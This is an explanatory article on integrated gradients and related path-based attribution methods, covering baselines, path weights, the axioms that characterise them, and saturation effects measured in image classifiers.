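# Weighting gradients along the path in integrated gradients and related attribution methods

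## Gradients, baselines and paths

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network. It moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual input and adds up gradients along the way. The result is a list of attributions, which are numbers giving how much of a change in the output the method credits to each input feature, such as a pixel or a word. Related methods assign attributions to parts inside the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave IG its standard form. Many later methods keep most of that form and change the factor that multiplies each gradient.

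People compute attributions mostly for practical reasons, such as checking a prediction or finding a fault in a network. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the attributions fell on a few pixels that seem to be lesions, which a specialist can compare with their own reading of the image. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the architecture never fully combined its atom features with its atom-pair features. Attributions also showed that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign that the answer should be yes or no.

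The gradient of a function F with respect to input i, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient, which is the same everywhere, and practitioners have long read coefficients as a measure of importance. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, so its value at a given input describes how F behaves only near that input.

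### Why one gradient can mislead

The function F(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so an attribution based on that gradient gives x no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example in the form of a one-neuron network.

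The flat part is an example of saturation, where the output hardly changes and gradients therefore carry little information about what produced it. Switching features off, the obvious alternative to gradients, can fail there too. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs whose output equals min(i₁ + i₂, 1). When both inputs are 1, both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so removing one input at a time would suggest that neither matters.

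Something similar happens in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that an image classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on those regions, they blacked them out, and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is only one photograph, and blacking out parts of an image can lower a score merely because the result looks unlike the training data. But here the score did not fall, which makes it hard to believe that those pixels mattered.

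### From small steps to an integral

The way round saturation is to collect gradients from before the flat stretch as well. That takes a starting point and a route. The starting point is the baseline, written x′: the reference input from which the method measures the change in output. The route is the path, a continuous curve γ(α) that begins at the baseline when the position α is 0 and ends at the input x when α is 1. IG uses the straight line,

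γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′).

With a photograph as input and a black image as baseline, the points on this line are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.

Now cut the line into m equal steps. In each step feature i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m. If the step is short, the output changes by roughly the sum, over all features, of gradient times movement, and it is natural to credit feature i with its own term in that sum. Adding its terms over all the steps gives

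IGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m,  for k = 1 to m.

As m grows, the sum becomes an integral:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The movement can be placed outside the integral only because it is the same in every step. Multiplying the average gradient by the total distance is then equivalent to multiplying the gradient at each step by the movement in that step and adding the results. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, describes the integral as a sum of each pixel's gradient times the change in that pixel. On a curved path, the movement varies between steps and has to stay inside the integral. The general formula is then ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × (dγᵢ/dα) dα, and any method of this form is a path method.

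For min(x, 1) with five steps of length 0.4, the method reads gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. They are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With twenty-five steps it is 0.96. The exact integral is 1, since the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, for an average of ½ across a distance of 2. With a single step, the method uses only the gradient at the input, so the estimate is 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that this one-step version, with a baseline of zero, is the older method known as gradient × input. For Shrikumar and colleagues' two-input network, with both baseline values at 0, IG gives each input ½.

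In both examples the attributions add up to the rise in the output. This property is completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It holds for IG in general, and the proof takes two lines. The chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes along the path, and the fundamental theorem of calculus adds that rate up:

dF(γ(α))/dα = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

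F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ [dF(γ(α))/dα] dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

The proof requires F to be continuous and its gradient to exist almost everywhere along the path. The function min(x, 1) meets both conditions despite its kink at x = 1, because the path crosses the kink at a single point. The gradient condition fails if the path runs along a crease. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) does not exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

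The argument does not require a straight path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, note that completeness holds for every path method, by the corresponding theorem for line integrals. Changing the path between the same endpoints can change how the total is divided among the features, but not the total itself. Researchers dispute whether further axioms single out the straight line.

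Completeness can also be used to check the numerical approximation of the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true difference, and they advise adding steps if the error is larger. For a translation network, which is highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000 steps. Completeness is a weak check on anything else, because a rule that assigned the whole difference to the top-left pixel would also satisfy it.

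### Choosing the baseline

An attribution measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of baseline matters with the function F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 because it does not change along the path, and the second gets 1. Both results are valid, since the first divides the credit for going from neither feature to both, while the second measures the effect of adding x₂ when x₁ is already present.

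For images the usual baseline is black, and for text Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. But a baseline of zeros can hide important features, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives any feature that equals its baseline value an attribution of 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, IG assigns blood sugar no part in the model's prediction of high risk. Similarly, with a black baseline, black pixels get an attribution of 0 even when they make up most of the object in the image, such as a killer whale.

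Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and the answer tends to come from the application. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which covers weather models, uses the climatological mean of each field as the baseline, so a positive attribution marks a feature that pushes the forecast above the model's output for average conditions. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) used a resting heart recording as the baseline because a signal of all zeros corresponds to no state of the body. They had to shift it until its heartbeats lined up with those in the recording under study, since a mismatch in timing produced gradients unrelated to the heart's condition.

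How much the choice of baseline affects measured results is less settled. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on 500 images, changing only the baseline almost doubled IG's score on DiffID, a test of attribution quality. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found less sensitivity to colour, with baselines of one constant colour giving much the same results as black on most measures. However, uniform noise cut the overlap between attributions and the object by 31% in one network and gave the best overlap of any baseline in another. These results are for a modified version of IG, so they do not show that plain IG would be equally insensitive to colour.

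### Neurons, edges and pairs of prompts

The same calculation can be applied to a hidden neuron, a unit between input and output that computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives and passes it on. As the input moves along the path, the activation usually changes at an uneven rate. It may rise sharply early on, stall, or fall back. The choice of multiplier therefore matters more for neurons than for input features, which change by the same amount in every step under IG.

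The main components of a language model are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Each component reads from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). Because these outputs add up, any component can influence any later one, even many layers further on. An edge is one such connection, from one component's output to a later component's input. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

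A sentence has no obvious equivalent of a black image, so work on edges uses pairs of prompts that differ in the feature under study. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should predict a word like "are". The baseline is the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", which leads to "is". The prompts differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, so comparing them isolates how the model handles that difference.

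Activation patching measures an edge's effect directly. It runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the activation on that edge with its value from the corrupted run, and measures how much the output changes. This needs a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from a single gradient, which according to *Beyond Patching* (2026) requires two forward passes and one backward pass however many edges there are. But as with min(x, 1), if the output is flat around the clean activation, the estimate is near zero even when patching the edge would change the output substantially. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts, a variant they call EAP-IG. Words like "key" and "keys" can't be blended directly, so the path runs between their embeddings, the vectors of numbers the model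 turns them into.

### What to multiply each gradient by

All these methods sum gradients along a path, but they differ in how they weight each gradient. IG gives equal weight to equal steps. In the min(x, 1) example, a gradient from the flat half of the path has the same weight as one from the rising half, and adds nothing only because it is zero. In a real network, the gradients on a nearly flat stretch are seldom exactly zero, and there may be many of them.

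Researchers have tried four kinds of multiplier for the gradients along the path. IG and the other path methods use the change in the feature over each step, which makes completeness hold. A second factor, a path weight g(α), can favour some stretches of the path over others, though *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that completeness then fails in general unless g equals 1 throughout. Other methods weight each gradient by the change in output over the step, so flat stretches count for little. For a hidden neuron, the multiplier can be the change in its activation. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the resulting score, known as conductance, has the form of a path method with the neuron in place of the input feature.

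## What the axioms say about weights

The case for multiplying each gradient by the feature's own movement rests on axioms, meaning properties that an attribution method should have whatever the network. The axioms concern path methods, which credit feature i with

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα,

where γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which feature i moves at position α. Where a feature moves fast, its gradient counts for more, and where it stands still, its gradient counts for nothing.

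### The same path at another speed

The rate of movement along the path is not a weight that one can choose freely, because speeding up on some stretches leaves the attribution unchanged. For min(x, 1) again, with x going from 0 to 2, the attribution at a steady speed was 1. If instead x = 2α², the movement starts slowly and speeds up. The rate is 4α, and x reaches the kink at α = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The integral of 4α from 0 to 1/√2 is again 1. The stretch where the function rises now takes up 71% of the range of α instead of 50%, but x moves more slowly there on average, and the two effects cancel.

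Moving along the same path at a different speed never changes the attributions. If the new path is γ(σ(s)), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, its velocity is γ′(σ(s)) × σ′(s). Substituting α = σ(s) in the integral absorbs the factor σ′(s) and gives back the original formula.

Nothing cancels a path weight g(α). Taking the gradients at the positions of the slow-starting path, then averaging them equally and multiplying by the total distance as in the IG formula, gives 2 × 0.71 = 1.41, although the output rose by only 1. This is equivalent to weighting the gradients on the steady path by g(α) = 1/(2√α), which favours positions near the baseline. The attribution is 41% too high even though this weight averages exactly 1 over the path. Adding a path weight therefore produces a different method, and changing the speed along the path cannot turn it back into IG.

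Completeness rules out such a weight. If a function of one feature is flat except for a short rise of 1 around position α₀, its output changes by 1, but its weighted attribution is close to g(α₀). For completeness to hold for every such function, a continuous g must equal 1 everywhere.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, prove a more general result for any fixed smooth path. They assume that a feature's attribution depends only on its trace, which is its gradient times its movement at each position. They also assume that for any function and feature, there is a second function under which that feature has the same trace and every other feature's trace is zero. This second assumption can fail on a path that crosses itself, because the gradient at the crossing must be the same on both visits. Under the second function, the other features get no attribution,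 so by completeness the one feature gets the whole change in output, which is the unweighted integral of its trace. The feature has the same trace under the original function, so it gets the same attribution there. Zhang and colleagues list indifference to speed among their axioms, but their proof never uses it.

The theorem's conclusion depends much more on the assumption about traces. A method that weights each gradient by the change in output over the step violates this assumption, because that change depends on all the features at once. The theorem therefore excludes such methods by assumption and gives no separate reason to reject them.

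### The same endpoints by another path

Changing the route, unlike changing the speed, alters the attributions. For F = x₁x₂, the gradient is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both gradients equal α, which is why IG gave each feature ½. If x₁ moves first, its gradient stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₁ receives no attribution. Then x₂ moves with a gradient of 1 and receives the full attribution of 1.

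| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Along the curve x₂ = x₁² | ⅓ | ⅔ |

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this example with a path inside the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis. The attribution to x₁ is the area under the path, and the attribution to x₂ is the area above it. A different path divides the square differently, but the two areas still fill it.

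### Five axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues defended IG with a list of axioms, of which five matter here.

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their designers built them.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a × F + b × G, its attributions are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- Dummy: a feature on which the output does not depend gets 0.
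- Completeness: the attributions sum to the total change in output, as before.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Implementation invariance excludes some well-known methods. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces gradients with ratios of finite changes. The chain rule does not hold for such ratios, so its attributions can depend on how the network's layers are arranged.

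Path methods satisfy the first four axioms, though the usual conditions for completeness are slightly too weak. Lerma and Lucas show that a function can be continuous, have a gradient almost everywhere and still violate completeness. Their example is Cantor's staircase, which rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so the integral of its gradient is 0 instead of 1. They add the condition that there is a limit on how steeply the function can change between any two points. Common networks meet this condition over a bounded range of inputs.

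### A theorem about sharing costs

Decades earlier, economists worked on the same problem in the form of how to divide the joint cost of an order among several people who each order a different good. Each person corresponds to a feature, the size of their order to the feature's value, the joint cost to the network's output, and an empty order to the baseline. IG corresponds to a method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*.

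The origin of the multiplier is clearest when orders come in whole units. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, build up the order in steps, from nothing to the full amount, and charge each rise in cost to someone. Linearity alone (they need only additivity) allows a method to charge a step to a person whose order did not change, much as postal services charge the same for rural and urban letters despite the difference in cost. The dummy axiom rules this out, since it would make people pay for costs they did not cause. The only methods left raise one person's order at a time and charge the whole increase to that person, or are averages of such methods. This is the discrete form of gradient times own movement, and it leaves no room for a further weight because each increase is counted exactly once.

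Friedman proved the corresponding theorem for continuous quantities in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). Any cost-sharing method that satisfies linearity and dummy is an average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. Each path is monotone, meaning that no quantity reverses direction along it.

IG's best-known rival, the Shapley–Shubik method, switches features from baseline to input value one at a time and averages the results over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), it gives each feature ½. IG gives everything to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is the amount of computation, because an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features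 and so 10,000! possible orders.

### Why the theorem does not carry over

Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman's theorem to support a stronger conclusion, that path methods are the only attribution methods satisfying implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They gave no proof, remarking only that cost sharing is attribution with a zero baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the claim is false. Friedman's setting assumes that a larger order never costs less and that no one's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions admits methods that satisfy the four axioms but are not path methods.

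Their counterexample again uses F = x₁x₂, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0).

1. x₂ rises to 1 while x₁ is 0. Its gradient is 0, so it gets nothing.
2. x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ is 1. Its gradient is 1, so it gets 1.
3. x₂ falls back to 0 while x₁ is 1. Its gradient is 1 and its movement is −1, so it gets −1.

The attributions are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, as completeness requires. But F is non-decreasing in each feature on the unit square, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths could give a negative attribution here. The method satisfies all four axioms but lies outside the class that Friedman's theorem describes. It also assigns −1 to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline.

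This is still a path method, but its path doubles back. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the four axioms at least force a method to be an average over paths of limited length. For smooth functions, they don't. A counterexample with two features takes the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ at the input, adds it to IG's first attribution, and subtracts it from the second. It satisfies the axioms because the attributions have the same sum as before, the rule is linear and depends only on F, and the extra term vanishes if F does not depend on one of the features. No average over paths of limited length can match it, because such an average is never larger than the length limit times the largest gradient, and a function with very fine ripples can have tiny gradients and a huge mixed derivative.

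Lundstrom and colleagues correct the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline to their input values. This excludes the path that doubles back and the rule with the mixed derivative, which gives attributions of 1½ and −½ for x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For functions with continuous gradients, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages over monotone paths.

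The proof adds a linear function to the network F so that the sum, like a cost function, never decreases as the inputs grow. A steep enough linear function exists because the gradient of F is bounded over a bounded range of inputs. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and linearity then allows the contribution of the added function to be subtracted. The result extends to networks with kinks, provided that the attribution exists and almost none of the paths run along a kink.

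The repaired theorem leaves open only the choice of monotone paths and how much each path counts in the average. Within each path, every gradient is weighted only by the feature's own movement.

### Symmetry and units

Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to single out the straight line among possible paths, claiming that IG is the only path method that satisfies it. Lerma and Lucas show that this claim also fails. Symmetry applies only when two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, so in every other case the path does not have to be straight.

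Lerma and Lucas construct a path whose bend grows with the differences between the two features' values and disappears when there are none. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), the path is (t², t² + t) for t from 0 to 1. For F = x₁x₂, it gives attributions of 7/6 and 5/6, while IG gives 1 and 1. This doesn't violate symmetry, because the features end at different values. The example refutes the claim of uniqueness, though they call it artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it.

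Symmetry alone doesn't relate the path for one pair of endpoints to the path for another. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) adds this link with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same if a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the network changes to match. When all the features differ from their baselines, a suitable choice of units puts every baseline value at 0 and every input value at 1. A path method that satisfies the axiom must therefore use the same path, rescaled to fit, for every such pair of endpoints. Between (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), all the features share the same starting value and the same ending value, so symmetry applies and forces them to move together. IG is therefore the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms.

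Their other results start from all methods that use a baseline. One adds proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. They admit that this seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for a network. Another adds symmetric monotonicity. If one feature's gradient is nowhere larger than another's, its attribution per unit of movement may not be larger either, even when the two features belong to different functions.

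Another result specifies the attributions for products of powers and extends them to other smooth functions by approximation. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), IG divides the total between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 100 to 1, in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally.

None of these characterisations assumes a straight-line path, and only the one based on units restricts itself to path methods. So Sarpong and Commey go too far when they caution that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. But each characterisation needs an axiom that a reasonable person could reject, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single method is best for every purpose.

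### Rotating the coordinates

*Interpretability*, a short post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research about attributions between a network's layers, arrives at the straight line by a different argument. The activations of a hidden layer form a vector, which can be described in any set of perpendicular axes, and the post argues that no set is more correct than another. It therefore adds a fifth axiom to implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity. Under this axiom, if the axes are rotated so that the activation vector lies along the first one, that coordinate should receive the full attribution and the others should receive zero, since they are not active.

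The accompanying proof sketch uses a function that penalises any departure from the straight line. In two dimensions, let u₁ be the distance travelled in the direction from baseline to activation, and u₂ the distance off to the side. The function is, up to a constant,

F = u₁ × exp(−z u₂²), with z > 0.

On the straight line u₂ stays at 0 and u₁ gets everything. On any other path u₂ leaves 0 and comes back, and integration by parts gives its attribution as

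A(u₂) = ∫ (1 − exp(−z u₂²)) du₁.

The quantity in brackets is positive whenever the path is off the line. If the path is monotone in the original coordinates, u₁ never decreases, so the integral is positive. Averaging over several such paths cannot make it zero, so this step of the sketch is sound. For example, if z = 1 and the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by moving x₁ first and then x₂, the sideways coordinate receives about 0.20 out of a total of 1.41.

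It is unclear what using the same method after the rotation means. The calculation keeps the same curve and describes it in the new axes, but one could instead reapply a rule such as "move the first coordinate, then the second" in those axes. After the rotation, only the first coordinate differs between baseline and activation, so every monotone path in the new axes is the straight line. Every such rule then gives the first coordinate all the attribution and satisfies the fifth axiom, so the axiom, read literally, does not single out IG.

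The argument works if the method must also follow the same curve through activation space regardless of the choice of axes. That is a reasonable requirement for a hidden layer, and arguably what Apollo Research had in mind, but it is an additional premise. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the conclusion that the sketch draws from Friedman's theorem, so for networks the argument requires non-decreasing positivity as well.

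### Is completeness worth wanting?

The results so far constrain path weights only through completeness. Multiplying the gradients in IG by a nonnegative factor g(α) preserves implementation invariance, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance, proportionality, symmetric monotonicity and non-decreasing positivity. The weighted method also still gives zero to the inactive coordinates after Apollo Research's rotation. It fails only completeness and conditions that include completeness, such as the rule for products of powers. Whether equal weights are right therefore depends on whether completeness is worth having.

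A commenter on Apollo Research's post thought that completeness "doesn't seem like a property we need/want", and that no sensible method of attribution achieves it, whether for networks or for decisions in general. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. These objections are related, because caring less about gradients near the baseline means making g small there, which violates completeness.

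In reply, the post's authors asked whether the commenter would also reject Shapley values in ordinary games. They defended completeness as a way of normalising, because unbounded numbers can hardly be called attributions. They added that they were not very confident and had deliberately called IG a "decent" method, not the correct one.

The reply supports a weaker requirement than completeness. A non-negative path weight that averages 1 bounds each attribution by the feature's total movement times its largest gradient, and sets the scale so that attributions for linear functions add up to exactly the change in output. Apollo Research also gives up completeness when it combines many data points, because positive and negative attributions could cancel. It takes the root mean square instead, and reports that this seems workable in practice. Completeness doesn't prevent cancellation even for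 one input. In Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample, the attributions 1 and −1 cancel but still satisfy completeness.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection. It concerns users who want to know how a model behaves near a given input, for example whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the chance of a loan. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, the paper proves that attributions from any complete and linear method cannot guarantee better answers than random guessing.

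When a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's attribution at F(x) − F(x′). This difference does not determine whether the output is rising or falling at x. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect.

This result counts against using IG for local questions, but not against completeness for the question IG was built to answer, which is how to divide up the difference in output from the baseline. Dropping completeness does not solve the local problem by itself, because a path weight that includes gradients far from the input is still sensitive to the model's behaviour there. Only a weight concentrated close to the input comes near to measuring local behaviour.

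## How nonlinearity shapes attribution along the path

In a linear model, every path weight that averages 1 gives the same attributions. For F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradients are 3 and 2 everywhere on the path, so a single gradient from any point is enough to compute the attributions. Weighting the gradients by g(α) multiplies their integrals by the average of g, which leaves the attributions at 3 and 2 when that average is 1. A weight that follows the change in output is constant here because the output rises at a steady rate, so it also gives 3 and 2 once it is scaled to average 1.

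Some nonlinear networks also have a constant gradient along the path. One example is a network of ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for a summed input z, without biases (constants added to the sums). Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so along the line from an all-zero baseline, the output grows in proportion to α and the gradient stays the same. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits Hesse and colleagues with proving that one forward and one backward pass give the attributions of such a network. Path weights therefore matter only when the gradient changes along the path, as it does in most networks.

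### Large gradients where the output is flat

Sundararajan and colleagues tested for saturation in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by brightening 30 photographs from black to full brightness. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For most of them, the score of the top class had levelled off by about α = 0.2. The logits, which are the raw scores before the network's final softmax operation turns them into probabilities, levelled off too, as did the activations of inner layers. The plateau therefore isn't only an effect of softmax, which squashes probabilities near 1. The average curve in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients*, taken over 100 ImageNet images, also has a flat stretch before the rise, where the image is still too dark to recognise.

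A flat output does not imply small gradients. Take

F = min(5x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃

with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). On the straight line the last two terms cancel, so the output rises from 0 to 1 by α = 0.2 and then stays at 1. On the flat stretch, however, the gradient is (0, 3, −3).

| Stretch of the path | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, α from 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
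| Flat, α from 0.2 to 1 | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Whole path | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

Completeness holds on each stretch separately, so the attributions from the flat stretch sum to zero. But their size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, is 2.6 times that of the attributions from the rising stretch.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this ratio in three image classifiers, using 2,500 ImageNet images. For each image they found the position α* at which the logit of the labelled class first passed 90% of its total rise. They computed IG separately for the parts of the path before and after α*, using a baseline of zeros and 200 steps in total. By completeness, the part after α* accounts for only 10% of the change in output.

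| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of late attributions ÷ size of early ones | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| The same ratio, splitting at 99% of the rise | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of full IG to the early part | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of full IG to the late part | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The similarities are cosines, where 1 means that two maps are proportional and 0 that they are orthogonal. In all three networks, the finished IG map is more similar to the map from the part of the path where the output changed little. The early and late maps had similarities of only 0.26 to 0.47 with each other. Even the last 1% of the rise in output produced larger attributions than the first 99% in Inception-v3, and about equally large ones in ResNet-50.

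The length of the late stretch explains part of this. In Inception-v3, the late stretch is about 2.6 times as long as the early one, close to the 2.48 ratio of late to early attributions. But in VGG-19 the two stretches are almost equally long, and the late attributions are still 1.73 times as large. Miglani and colleagues note that individual gradients are smaller on the late stretch. Presumably they add up to more because they keep pointing the same way, while the early gradients change direction more and partly cancel. These comparisons of averages are rough, since the ratios vary from image to image.

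These results are for logits. Attributing the softmax probability p instead multiplies the gradient of the target logit by p(1 − p), by the chain rule. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The factors on the gradients of the other classes' logits add up to the same amount, so those contributions shrink too. For a confident prediction, softmax therefore suppresses the late gradients much as a path weight would. If the probability levels off near 0.5, though, the factor is largest on the plateau, and the late gradients gain influence. Completeness still holds, but the attributions now sum to the change in probability instead of the change in logit. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the attribution map, and they propose a method, Left-IG, that leaves out the late part of the path.

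### Where along the path attribution builds up

A more recent measurement seems to show the opposite. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) recorded the absolute change in the attributions at each step as a share of the total over all steps. On average over 100 ImageNet images, IG accumulated most of its attribution early, while the path was still far from the input.

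Other methods distributed attribution quite differently along the path. Integrated decision gradients, which weights each gradient by the change in output, had a sharp spike at the start. Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines drawn from the data, was nearly uniform. Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, which follows a path of probability distributions instead of single images, accumulated most of its attribution late.

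The two findings about IG are compatible because the studies measure different things. Murphy and Shrestha count the size of each change in a pixel's attribution, regardless of sign. Miglani and colleagues first add up the contributions within each stretch of the path, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a pixel receives +3 and −3 in the first two of ten steps, and +0.5 in each of the other eight. Its attribution changes by 6 in the early steps and 4 in the late ones, so the first measure places 60% of the change early. Under the second, the early contributions cancel, and the final attribution of 4 comes entirely from the late steps. Large early gradients that partly cancel would produce both results, though the two studies also differ in their samples and settings.

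Researchers disagree about which gradients along the path to trust. Miglani and colleagues distrust those on the plateau near the input. Murphy and Shrestha worry about those near the baseline, where the network is responding to images that barely resemble the input. In a two-dimensional test, they placed a bump in the function far from the input and moved it around. IG's attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input, even though the function near the input stayed the same. Sundararajan and colleagues had speculated that the network recognises strong features in a dim image, then adjusts its prediction using weaker ones as the image brightens. If so, the gradients on the plateau describe small adjustments rather than mere noise, and the problem is that they appear too large relative to the gradients that produced the prediction.

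### Noise in individual pixels

The rate at which the output changes along the path is the sum of every feature's gradient times its movement, and this sum can be close to zero while its terms are large. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) plotted this rate and the size of the gradient for a photograph. Between α = 0.3 and α = 1, the rate was close to zero but the gradient stayed large. The gradient there was almost at right angles to the path, so a small move in another direction would have changed the output more. They explain this by the shape of the function, which has much higher and much lower values close to any image on the path.

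An attribution map shows each pixel's term separately, so terms that cancel in the sum still appear on the map. In the three-feature example, x₂ and x₃ receive 3 and −3 and stand out more than x₁, which alone produced the rise. Whether these two attributions are noise is partly a matter of judgement. They describe the function correctly, since raising x₂ alone would raise the output. But if x₂ and x₃ were background pixels that the network had become sensitive to by accident, they would mislead a person looking for the evidence behind the prediction.

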